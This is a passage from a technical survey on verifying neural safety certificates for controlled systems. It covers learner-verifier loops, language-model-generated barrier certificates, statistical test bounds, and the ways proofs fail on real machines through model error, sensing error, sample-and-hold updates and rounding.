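The theorem assumes that the valid weights include a ball of some radius ε, which leaves room for error in every direction, and that the verifier always finds a counterexample if there is one. The search then finds valid weights in a number of rounds at most proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of weights in the last layer. For a six-dimensional quadrotor, Chen and colleagues combined ten functions of this form, with n = 210. If ε were 0.01, n²/ε² would be about 440 million, so the search could still take very long even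 though the theorem guarantees that it ends.

The guarantee also depends on the frozen layers. If no last layer combines with them to form a valid certificate, the engineer has to retrain the whole network, and may have to repeat this forever.

In the experiments, each method had eight runs of up to two hours. The double integrator is a point on a line with controlled acceleration, much like the cart.

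| System | Verifier | Proofs with fine-tuning | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 dimensions | Mixed-integer programming | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator, smaller region | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor, 6 dimensions | Mixed-integer programming | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor, 6 dimensions | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning the last layer raised the number of proofs from 13 to 23 in 32 runs. Most of the gain came with α,β-CROWN, whose released version at the time was slow at finding counterexamples. A verifier that is good at proving conditions can therefore still be poorly suited to training, because the learner needs counterexamples to improve.

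The region-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoids alternating between learner and verifier, but it can also run forever because its loss may never reach zero.

### Language models as learners

The proof does not depend on where a candidate certificate comes from, so the learner need not be a network trained by gradient descent. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), language models write certificates as formulas. The benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight dimensions, and 68 of them also need a controller. A program tests each formula at 5,000 sampled states and, if it finds no violation, passes the formula to an SMT solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, the next prompt includes it. The program also shows the model the solution to a similar problem it has already solved.

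| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

With the full method, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 systems at the first attempt, only eight more than with a single prompt. The other 41 it solved needed at least one more attempt, so most of the gain probably came from trying again with feedback. Taheri and colleagues conclude that language models cannot design valid certificates on their own, but the 41 systems solved with a single prompt suggest that this is too strong. Both models are also much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

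Some of the problems are easy. In one two-dimensional example, every step shrinks the system's distance from the origin to a hundredth of what it was, and the model's certificate is h = 0.5 − x₁² − x₂². The ten systems that Claude Sonnet 4 did not solve have complicated dynamics, including mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. For some of them the model found no valid formula, and for others the solver could not decide whether the formula was valid. A better language model would help only where the model failed to find a valid formula.

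The program sometimes replaces such terms with Taylor approximations, polynomials that closely match a function near a chosen point. A proof for the polynomials applies to the original system only if the conditions allow for the approximation error.

*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) trains a language model specifically to write certificates. It reports a higher success rate and greater efficiency than existing numerical and neural methods.

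### What a proof costs

One drawback is a smaller region. Mandal and colleagues replaced the circular docking area, 1 metre across, with a square 0.7 metres wide, because linear inequalities can describe a square exactly. The square has about 62% of the circle's area. For the double integrator, Chen and colleagues cut the region to about 15% of its original area so that the loop could succeed with α,β-CROWN.

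The six-dimensional proof holds only while the quadrotor stays inside a box 1 metre wide in each direction. The quadrotor starts about 0.3 metres from one side and moves towards that side at 0.95 metres per second, so it leaves the box after about a third of a second unless it slows down.

Engineers may also have to choose between a small network with a proof and a larger one that has passed every test but has no proof. Before verifying anything, Mandal and colleagues trained spacecraft controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each 4,000 times. A controller with two layers of 64 units docked and obeyed the safety rule in 100% of runs. Those with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 units also docked every time, but obeyed the rule in only 5% to 30% of runs. For the proofs, the researchers used two layers of 20 units because they wanted the smallest networks for which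 the loop finished in a reasonable time.

The loop also needs a model of the system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that most methods for training certificates and controllers together assume full knowledge of the system. The spacecraft and both systems in the fine-tuning experiments have dynamics that are linear apart from the controller, so they are among the easier cases.

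Limits on the actions are easy to leave out of a proof, but a proof that ignores them does not apply to a machine with limited motors. One example in BarrierBench has a separate, unlimited control for each of its four state variables. FOSSIL's training can penalise large actions, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the trained controller may still produce them. The spacecraft proofs do account for the limits, because the verifier checks a system that cuts off any thrust beyond 1 newton in either direction.

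It is harder to judge how much reward the policy loses, because these experiments mainly measure whether the loop finds a proof. In the spacecraft loop, training changes both the policy and the certificate, but the loss contains only the certificate conditions. It has no term for fuel use or docking time, so the policy could use more fuel and dock more slowly while the loss falls to zero. An engineer could add a reward term, but it would compete with the conditions and might keep the loss above zero.

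### Proofs while the agent is still learning

These loops prove only that the final policy is safe, not that the agent is safe while it learns by trial and error. The spacecraft controller first learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, where breaking a speed limit does no harm, and the loop began afterwards. To prove safety throughout learning, a verifier would have to approve every new policy before the agent used it. Reinforcement learning can change a policy thousands of times, and even one of the quickest spacecraft loops took about 20 minutes.

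Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, whose method produces proofs while an autonomous car drives. They first use FOSSIL to make many valid certificates for different starting regions, then train a network to predict a certificate's coefficients from its region. As the car drives, the network proposes a certificate for the current region and an SMT solver checks it. If the result is unsafe, a safe controller replaces the normal one. If the car is still unsafe, or no valid certificate arrives in time, the car stops.

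With FOSSIL alone, the success rate was 78%, and ten hours of training in advance raised it to 99%. Each proof holds only while the car stays inside a region estimated from simulated trajectories. The solver checks a car that follows existing controllers, which is easier than checking one that is learning a new policy as it drives.

If the dynamics are known, an engineer can instead prove that a control barrier function is valid before learning starts, then pass the agent's actions through a safety filter while it explores. One proof then covers every policy the agent tries, including random actions, as long as the filter always enforces the barrier condition. But the engineer needs the equations of the dynamics, or a proven bound on a model's error, before the agent takes its first action, and agents often have to explore because nobody has that information.

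## What do statistical guarantees establish?

An engineer who has no equations for the dynamics cannot use a verifier, but can still run the system or a simulator many times and count the failures. A statistical guarantee is a bound on the probability of failure, calculated from that count. Dawson and colleagues write that this way of checking a learned certificate takes the least computation, but gives "relatively soft guarantees". The guarantee's value depends on what the engineer samples and on whether the same samples were used in training.

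### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that tests are independent and that each has the same unknown probability p of showing a violation. The chance that N tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is above ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Therefore, once

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ,

a clean series of N tests shows with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ε. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, N has to be at least ln(0.001)/ln(0.99) = 687.3, so the engineer needs 688 tests.

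The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true violation rate were above 1%, fewer than one in a thousand such test series would show no violations. This does not mean there is a 99.9% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely a rate above 1% was before testing.

| Bound on the violation probability | Clean tests needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
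| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 688 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 |
| 0.0001% | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% takes only 229 more tests at a bound ε of 1%, but dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

At 95% confidence, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Three hundred episodes without a failure therefore give a bound of 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. For the sixteen training runs that CRABS completed without a violation, the exact formula gives 17%.

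If k of the N tests fail, the engineer adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N. One failure among the 688 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.3%.

### Sampled states and whole runs

An engineer can test single states or entire runs. If 688 random states all satisfy the invariance condition, the engineer can conclude that the condition fails on at most 1% of the sampled region. Every run could still end in failure, as in the earlier example where all trajectories escaped through 0.83% of the boundary. If 688 runs from random starting states all stay safe, the engineer can conclude that the next run from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of failing. This bounds the probability of failure directly and does not require a certificate.

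An engineer can also bound the probability that a run contains a violation by checking single states, but this takes far more data than watching whole runs. The engineer checks the invariance condition at one random step from each of many runs, using separate runs because states from the same run are not independent. If the condition fails at a share ε of steps, a run of T steps contains Tε violations on average, so the probability that it contains any is at most Tε. For runs of 1,000 steps, a bound of 1% requires ε to be at most 0.001%. Establishing this takes about 690,000 checks without a failure, while watching 688 whole runs without a violation gives the same bound.

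Bounds on runs have a time limit. If every test lasted 100 steps, the result does not cover a failure at step 101.

Sampled states can support a claim about every state if the engineer also knows a Lipschitz constant and the samples are dense enough. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) compared an earlier method of this kind with their own, which samples whole trajectories. For a two-dimensional model of an electric motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples to show with 99% confidence that the motor was safe from every permitted start. Their own method used 1,000 trajectories to show, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of runs would fail. This guarantee is weaker, but the method scales much better. On a four-dimensional system, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method a uselessly low guaranteed confidence of 10⁻³⁰,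 while 1,000 trajectories were enough for their method to bound the failure rate at about 2%.

### When the policy or the starting states change

The tests sample runs from one distribution, which depends on the starting states, the policy and the dynamics. Suppose a policy always fails when the machine starts in one corner of a room and never fails otherwise, and 0.5% of test runs start in that corner. A 1% bound on the failure rate is then correct for the test distribution, but if the owner starts the machine in that corner half the time, half of its runs fail.

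Suppose the failure rate is at most ε when starting states are drawn as in testing. If no starting state is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most Kε. With ε = 1%, the bound reaches 100% at K = 100 and gives no information from there on.

A new policy is harder to allow for, because it can change which states the system visits at every step. A new policy also affects bounds over sampled states. A barrier certificate can fail under the new policy at states that passed under the old one. A control barrier function avoids this problem, but the new policy may visit its violation set far more often. Kushwaha and Biron's margin for model error similarly stopped being valid when the policy changed.

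The engineer can repeat the tests after every update, but then has to allow for the greater chance that some bad policy passes by luck. To keep an overall confidence of 99.9% across 1,000 policies, each policy needs a δ of one in a million. At a bound of 1%, that means 1,375 clean runs per policy, or about 1.4 million in total. Tests on a real machine can also cause accidents.

### When the test data were also the training data

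The formula assumes that the samples had no influence on the certificate. Training adjusts h until it meets the conditions at the training samples, so finding no violations there may show only that the network has fitted those samples. A large enough network could meet the conditions at every training state and still violate them almost everywhere else.

The simplest solution is to keep some data out of training. The original bound applies with 688 fresh samples, regardless of the network's size or how it was trained.

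A *generalisation bound* instead allows for every network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks, the chance that at least one with a violation probability above ε passes all N samples is at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ. Choosing among 100 candidates therefore raises the required number of samples from 688 to 1,146. Dawson and colleagues' satellite certificate has about 68,000 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, M is about 2 to the power of 2.2 million, and bounding the violation probability at 1% requires about 150 million samples, whereas they trained the certificate on 100,000. More refined bounds need fewer samples, but Dawson and colleagues say generalisation bounds tend to be conservative.

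*Scenario optimisation*, a method from control engineering, takes advantage of the fact that only a few samples may determine the result. Suppose an engineer chooses d parameters to satisfy a constraint in each of N random scenarios, and the problem is convex, so that any average of two valid choices is also valid. At most d of the scenarios then determine the best choice. Removing any of the others would not change it, so they act much like test data. The guarantee requires

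Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

With one parameter, this is the original formula and needs 688 samples for a bound of 1%. With ten parameters, it needs about 2,260.

Training a whole neural network is not a convex problem, so the number of parameters no longer limits how many samples matter. Rickard and colleagues count those samples during training instead. Their program keeps a *compression set*, a subset of the training trajectories that would produce exactly the same certificate if the program trained on them alone. It adds a trajectory only if its loss is at least as large as that of any trajectory in the set and it would push the parameters in a conflicting direction. A smaller final set gives a better bound. If the loss remains too high, the program can discard the trajectories in the set and train again, but they still count towards the set's size.

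The table compares the resulting bounds with those from simply checking whether the same 1,000 trajectories were safe. All have a confidence of 99.999%.

| System | Bound for the trained certificate | Bound from direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, always safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight dimensions, always safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two dimensions, sometimes unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

In the last system, about 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe. Direct testing gave a better bound in every case and took seconds, while training the certificate took about two hours for the first system and nine for the last. For an engineer who only wants to know how often the system fails, the certificate adds nothing. Rickard and colleagues argue that it is useful in itself and could later help design controllers.

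Abate presents this approach as a way to remove the solver from the loop between learner and verifier. The training samples replace it, so the engineer does not need a model of the system. The loop then produces a bound on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that covers every state.

### Conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction*, a machine learning method for measuring uncertainty, gives a similar bound by ranking runs by how close they came to the unsafe set. If 689 runs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the first 688 are safe and the last is not is at most 1/689, or about 0.15%.

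This figure is lower than 1% because it is an average over all the test series the engineer might have drawn. In an unlucky series, the tests miss most of the failures, and the true failure rate is higher than this average. A bound that holds in 99.9% of series is again 1%. Lin and Bansal (2023) proved in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* that the two methods lead to the same formula, including when some tests fail.

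The researchers applied the method to three simulated cars that have to avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. A neural network had learned which starting states were safe and how to steer the cars. The researchers drew starting states from the learned safe set and simulated a full trajectory from each. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 trajectories ended in a collision, so with 90% confidence at most 0.021% of the set was unsafe.

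The formula also lets an engineer accept a weaker bound in exchange for a larger safe set. When Lin and Bansal allowed no collisions among the samples, they could guarantee a set with a volume of 0.56, of which at most 0.001% was unsafe. When they allowed some, the volume rose to 0.81 and the bound to 0.026%. Choosing a set after seeing the results normally weakens the guarantee, but here the chance of a wrong bound was 10⁻¹⁶ for each set. If they compared a million sets, the chance that any of the bounds was wrong would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

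A statistical test cannot improve a poor network. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, Lin and Bansal found no set that was at most 0.01% unsafe. After they trained the network further on the outcomes of simulated trajectories, a set with a volume of 0.19 passed the test.

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses split conformal prediction to check control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations, and tests the method on point masses and simple wheeled vehicles. The paper proposes this method as an alternative to solvers and bound propagation, whose bounds are often loose. But the conformal guarantee is weaker than a sound verifier's, because the check can approve a certificate that is invalid in a small part of the state space.

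### Probably approximate barrier certificates

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses these methods both to bound how often a learned policy fails and to choose what it trains on. The policy learns from images of a simulated robot. A second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and each certificate is a linear function of that list.

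Their program runs the policy 1,000 times, labels each run safe or unsafe, and fits two certificates. One gives a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one. The program also uses the numbers of violations to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run breaks the safety rules, with δ = 0.1%. The region between the two certificates contains the states whose safety is most uncertain. Training then continues from starting states whose runs are likely to pass through that region, and the program computes new bounds for the new policy.

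The experiments used CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Every method below the first row of the table had the same amount of further training. Curriculum adversarial training is an existing method that deliberately disturbs the agent as it learns. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Further training | Ant: failure bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: failure bounds | CartPole: reward |
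|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% to 41% | 0.62 | 21% to 48% | 0.80 |
| Starts chosen with the certificates | 9% to 18% | 0.94 | 10% to 15% | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 0.81 | 21% to 43% | 0.91 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9% to 24% | 0.96 | 10% to 19% | 0.95 |

Using the certificates to choose starting points for training gave the lowest upper bounds on both tasks, while ordinary training barely changed the bounds. This is good evidence that even rough certificates can identify useful starting points. However, the lower bounds imply that the best policy still fails in about one run in eleven, so these results are not evidence that the policies are safe.

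The reported bounds may also be too low. Prashant and Easwaran compute them with the formula

ε = (m + √(2m ln(1/δ)))/N, where m = k + d − 1,

for k violations and d parameters. They derive it from a theorem on scenario optimisation, but it gives smaller values than the theorem allows. With 1,000 runs, no violations and two parameters, the formula gives 0.47% and the theorem 0.92%. With 100 violations and ten parameters, the figures are about 15% and 21%.

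The bounds apply only if runs in deployment come from the same distribution as the sampled runs. Prashant and Easwaran state this assumption and also assume that every starting state is safe.

### Certificates for random dynamics

Testing bounds the probability of failure but doesn't explain why the system is safe. A *supermartingale certificate* proves such a bound from the system's dynamics. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes these certificates as the probabilistic counterparts of Lyapunov and barrier functions.

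For safety, it is convenient to use a risk score W = 1 − h, where h is at most 1. The conditions are

1. W(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
2. W(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
3. the expected value of W at the next state is at most W(x), at every state x that is not unsafe.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most W(x₀), the score at the start. If each run stops when it becomes unsafe, the average score cannot rise above W(x₀). Each failed run ends with a score of at least 1 and no run has a score below 0, so the share of failed runs is at most W(x₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality, the basis of the older bound that Cosner and colleagues replaced.

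Suppose a robot on a narrow path moves one place forwards or backwards at each step with equal probability. It docks and stops for good at place 0, and falls off an edge at place 100. The score W = x/100, where x is the robot's current place, meets all three conditions because the two possible moves cancel on average. A robot that starts at place 1 is therefore guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of ever falling, and its actual chance is exactly 1%.

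A series of 688 tests without a failure also gives a bound of 1%, but the certificate's bound is stronger because it has no time limit and no confidence level. It also holds separately for every starting state with W ≤ 0.01, so it doesn't depend on how often the robot starts from each of those states. To get this bound, the engineer needs a model of the random dynamics and a proof that the third condition holds at every state. The proof is harder than for a system without randomness because the verifier also has to bound an average over the noise at each state.

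### How a small slack adds up

A trained certificate may meet the third condition only approximately. Suppose the expected score can rise by up to c at each step. For a run of T steps, define

M = W(xₜ) + c(T − t),

where t is the number of steps taken so far. At each step, the expected value of W rises by at most c while the other term falls by exactly c, so M is a supermartingale. M is also at least 1 at every unsafe state, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most its starting value, W(x₀) + cT.

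With W(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. A per-step error of one hundredth of the starting score has made the bound eleven times as large. After 9,900 steps the bound reaches 1 and gives no information.

The robot on the path has exactly this slack if a light wind raises its chance of moving forwards from 50% to 50.5%. Its true chance of ever falling is then about 2.3%, so the bound is loose. The bound is nearly exact for some other systems. Suppose a gust has a 0.01% chance of blowing a robot straight off the edge at every step, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot's risk of falling within 1,000 steps is 9.5%. A certificate with W = 0 at every safe state has c = 0.0001 and gives a bound of 10%.

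In a system without randomness, the total error stays bounded if the certificate corrects part of its shortfall at each step. In a random system, however, each step can bring a new chance of failure, and later steps cannot undo an earlier failure.

The slack c has to cover the worst state, so an average over samples cannot establish it. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot starts 10 units from its target and at each step moves 0.01 units forwards or slips back by the same distance. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, and its distance from the target is a certificate that it will arrive. Between 7 and 3 units from the target, the ground slopes and the robot slips more often. If the slope is steep enough, the robot always slips at the slope's midpoint and can never pass it, even though the required decrease still holds on more than half of the route.

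Reinforcement learning can supply candidates for these certificates too. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that meets its specification with probability one yields a supermartingale certificate. For example, suppose an agent has to reach a goal and stay there, and earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The expected value V rises as the agent approaches the goal, so 1/(1 − γ) − V falls, as the certificate requires.

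They tested this on a small grid world, where they could solve for the value function and check the conditions at every state. A trained critic would have to be very accurate to pass the same check. If the agent takes up to H steps on average to reach the goal, the theorem guarantees an expected fall of only (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 500, this is about 0.00007 on a scale from 0 to 100, so even a critic whose error never exceeds 0.0001 could break the condition.

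## What can still fail after a certificate has been proved?

Proving that a certificate is valid means proving a formula, and the formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify contains a model of the dynamics, a range of allowed actions and a set of safe states. The proof applies to a real machine only if the machine moves as the model predicts and can carry out every action in the range, and the safe set contains no hazards. A filter that enforces the certificate in continuous time also needs the exact state, a new action at every instant and exact arithmetic. Real machines meet these conditions only approximately.

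### When the machine moves differently from the model

Suppose the model predicts that the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, but the true rate is f(x) + g(x)u + d. The certificate then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∇h·d.

The filter cannot compute ∇h·d, because it does not know the error d. If d has length at most D, the worst possible value is −‖∇h‖D, so the filter has to enforce

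∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖D.

If the gradient of h has length 2 and the modeled dynamics are off by at most 0.1, the margin is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With α = 1, the filter lets the predicted h fall only while h is above 0.2, so the machine loses the use of the outer strip of its certified set. Without the margin, h could fall to −0.2, as it could with a learning error of 0.2.

The error may also depend on the action. Dawson and colleagues write its effect on dh/dt as a(x) + b(x)u, where b comes from errors in modelling the actuators. Suppose the cart's brakes are 10% weaker than modelled, so they slow it by 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2. At position 6 and speed 4, full braking would hold h at zero under the model. With the weaker brakes, h starts to fall at 0.4 metres per second, and the cart overruns the limit by 0.44 metres.

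Small violations of this kind occur on real robots. In experiments with a ground robot, *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports that the value of a learned certificate occasionally fell slightly below zero because of model mismatch and measurement noise, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports similar dips during a flight down a cluttered hallway, although the quadrotor still met every original safety constraint. Forward invariance failed in both cases, but only by amounts the designers had allowed for.

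### What a calibrated model has to guarantee

The margin is valid only if the bound D holds. If engineers learn the dynamics from data, they need a *calibrated* model, one that gives an interval with each prediction and whose intervals contain the true value as often as stated. A safety proof requires more than this, because the interval has to contain the true dynamics every time the filter relies on it. If a filter uses the model 100 times a second and 95% of the intervals are right on average, about 300 of the 6,000 intervals in a minute are wrong, and these could all occur near the boundary of the certified set.

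An ensemble of networks, such as the five in CRABS, does not provide this guarantee, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Other methods get a bound by making an assumption:

- *Robust* control barrier functions assume that the engineer already knows a bound on the error. It has to cover the worst conditions, so the filter is cautious all the time.
- *Robust adaptive* versions estimate the error while the machine runs, but typically assume that it equals a known matrix times an unknown constant vector. If the matrix is wrong, the guarantee is lost.
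- A *Gaussian process* predicts a mean and a standard deviation at every state. A multiple of the standard deviation can bound the error at all states at once, but only if the true dynamics are as smooth as the engineer's chosen model assumes.
- Conformal prediction sets the interval from past errors, and in its basic form assumes that the order of past and future errors does not matter.

A change in the wind violates the last assumption. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives recent errors more weight. Its quadrotor learns a correction to its model in flight, and a filter enforces the condition for the worst error in the current interval. In a test, the 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 metres per second while keeping a safe distance from two obstacles. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes limits on how abruptly the dynamics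 can change.

Discounting old data quickly also limits the confidence level the method can reach. Suppose a sample's weight shrinks by 1% with every step. All past samples together then have less than 99 times the weight of the new one, so the formula gives an infinitely wide interval at any confidence level of 99% or more, and no action can satisfy the resulting condition.

If the dynamics change without warning, for example because an actuator fails, no interval based on old data is reliable. Earlier safe-learning methods based on Gaussian processes assumed unchanging dynamics, as Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*. They accept that violations are inevitable when this assumption fails, and prove that, under certain conditions, the agent relearns its dynamics and returns to the safe set.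 This guarantee is useful only if leaving the set does no serious harm, so it would help a vehicle that strays from its lane but not one that hits a wall.

### When the filter has the wrong state

Even with a perfect model, the filter gives wrong answers if it starts from the wrong state. If the cart's sensors place it 0.1 metres too far back and measure its speed as 4 instead of 4.1, the filter overestimates h by 0.3 metres. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that robust versions of control barrier functions usually assume the filter receives the true state.

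*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a condition that drops this assumption. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε a bound on its distance from the true one. Let L₁ be the Lipschitz constant of ∇h·f + αh, the part of the invariance condition that does not involve the action, and L₂ that of ∇h·g, which multiplies the action. The left side of the condition can then differ between the two states by at most ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖), so it is enough to enforce

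∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖).

The required margin grows with the size of the action. If εL₂ is larger than the length of ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂), a stronger action raises the requirement faster than it raises dh/dt, so the filter may have no solution. For the cart, this happens when its speed is smaller than the error in the speed, because the estimate does not determine whether the cart is moving towards the limit. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested this type of filter on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

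These certificates are harder to find than ordinary ones, and in 2022 Dawson and colleagues knew of no published method for learning them. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) keep an ordinary certificate and train a network to choose the margin. They compared the resulting filter with others on a simulated 12-dimensional quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle. The table gives results for 1,000 flights per filter at the larger of two error levels.

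| Filter | Collisions | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Smaller fixed margin settings | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Larger fixed margin settings | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One action that is safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the part without the action | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

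The filter in the fourth row can get stuck in front of an obstacle when the quadrotor may be slightly left or slightly right of the obstacle's centre, because no single sideways action is right for both positions. The fifth filter avoids this by using the estimated state for the part of the condition that involves the action. This can introduce an error, but a quick calculation after each step can often confirm that the chosen action was safe for every possible state. The learned margin is faster and less cautious, but has no such guarantee.

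Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. It collided in 3 of 10 trials with an ordinary filter and in none with the learned margin. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the recorded paths show that the ordinary filter had the obstacles in the wrong places. The researchers knew about the drift and the added error in advance and set the error bound to cover both. A robot in an unfamiliar place may not have such a bound.

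### When the filter holds an action between updates

A computer measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next update, so it checks the invariance condition only when it chooses. Suppose the cart's filter updates once a second. At position 5 and speed 2, h = 4, and with α = 1 the condition allows full acceleration. The cart then accelerates for a full second, whereas in continuous time the filter would reduce the acceleration as h fell. It reaches position 8 at speed 4, where h = −2. It needs 4 metres to stop and has only 2, so it will cross the limit even though the certificate is valid and the filter satisfied the condition at its last check.

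In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive margins that prevent this. One is LΔT, where T is the time between updates, Δ is the highest rate at which the state can change and L is the Lipschitz constant of dh/dt + αh for a fixed action. For the cart at speeds up to 4, this is about 18T. A less cautious version uses a bound η on how quickly dh/dt can fall while the action stays constant. In the notation used here, if αT is at most 1, the filter enforces

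dh/dt ≥ −αh + ηT/2

at each update. For the cart η is 4, so the margin is 2T. With one update a second, the filter no longer lets the cart accelerate at position 5. The cart keeps its speed of 2 and reaches position 7 with h = 2. The price is that the filter lets h start to fall only while it is above 2 metres. With 100 updates a second, this shrinks to 2 centimetres.

The designer can also predict the state at the next update. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) sets a condition on h at that predicted state, with a margin that also grows with T. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that without a margin, a slightly enlarged set is still forward invariant if the error from holding the action is small enough. The enlarged set may contain unsafe states.

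Slow updates are especially troublesome where the action has no immediate effect on h. If the cart is standing at the limit, dh/dt is zero whatever the action, so an ordinary filter allows full acceleration and the cart crosses before the next update. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, found this problem on a real quadrotor whose filter was supposed to stop it from hitting the floor. The filter updated about six times a second. Its thrust correction jumped rapidly between −14% and +37% of the quadrotor's weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set. They tried three repairs:

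- Near the problem states, the filter switched towards a backup controller. The quadrotor stayed in the safe set and the jumps almost disappeared, but this requires a backup controller that is known to be safe.
- Rotating the safe set moved the problem states to where they did no harm. However, the rotated function may not be a valid certificate, so it needs a new proof.
- Five flat boundaries replaced the original curved one. The quadrotor briefly left the new, smaller set but stayed inside the original. This repair gave up a large part of the original set.

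### When the computer rounds its numbers

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a network running on a computer rounds its results. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, and changing the order of the operations can change the answer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

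Those networks were classifiers designed to deceive, so they are not evidence that rounding often invalidates a safety certificate. Near 10 metres, single-precision numbers are about a millionth of a metre apart, which is far less than the other errors in this section. But a proof can also fail because of rounding when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for and found inputs where a pre-trained network broke a property that a complete verifier had reported as proved.

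A verifier can allow for rounding by proving the condition with a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. This makes the condition stricter, so a certificate with no margin to spare, such as the cart's, cannot meet it. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which makes the rounding error easier to bound. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025), the proof itself accounts for errors in sensing, actuation and computation. The paper treats control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other introduces the errors.

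### When the filter has no admissible action

All these margins require stronger actions, and actuators have limits. With α = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the cart at h = 0.1 would have to increase h, but full braking can only hold h constant.

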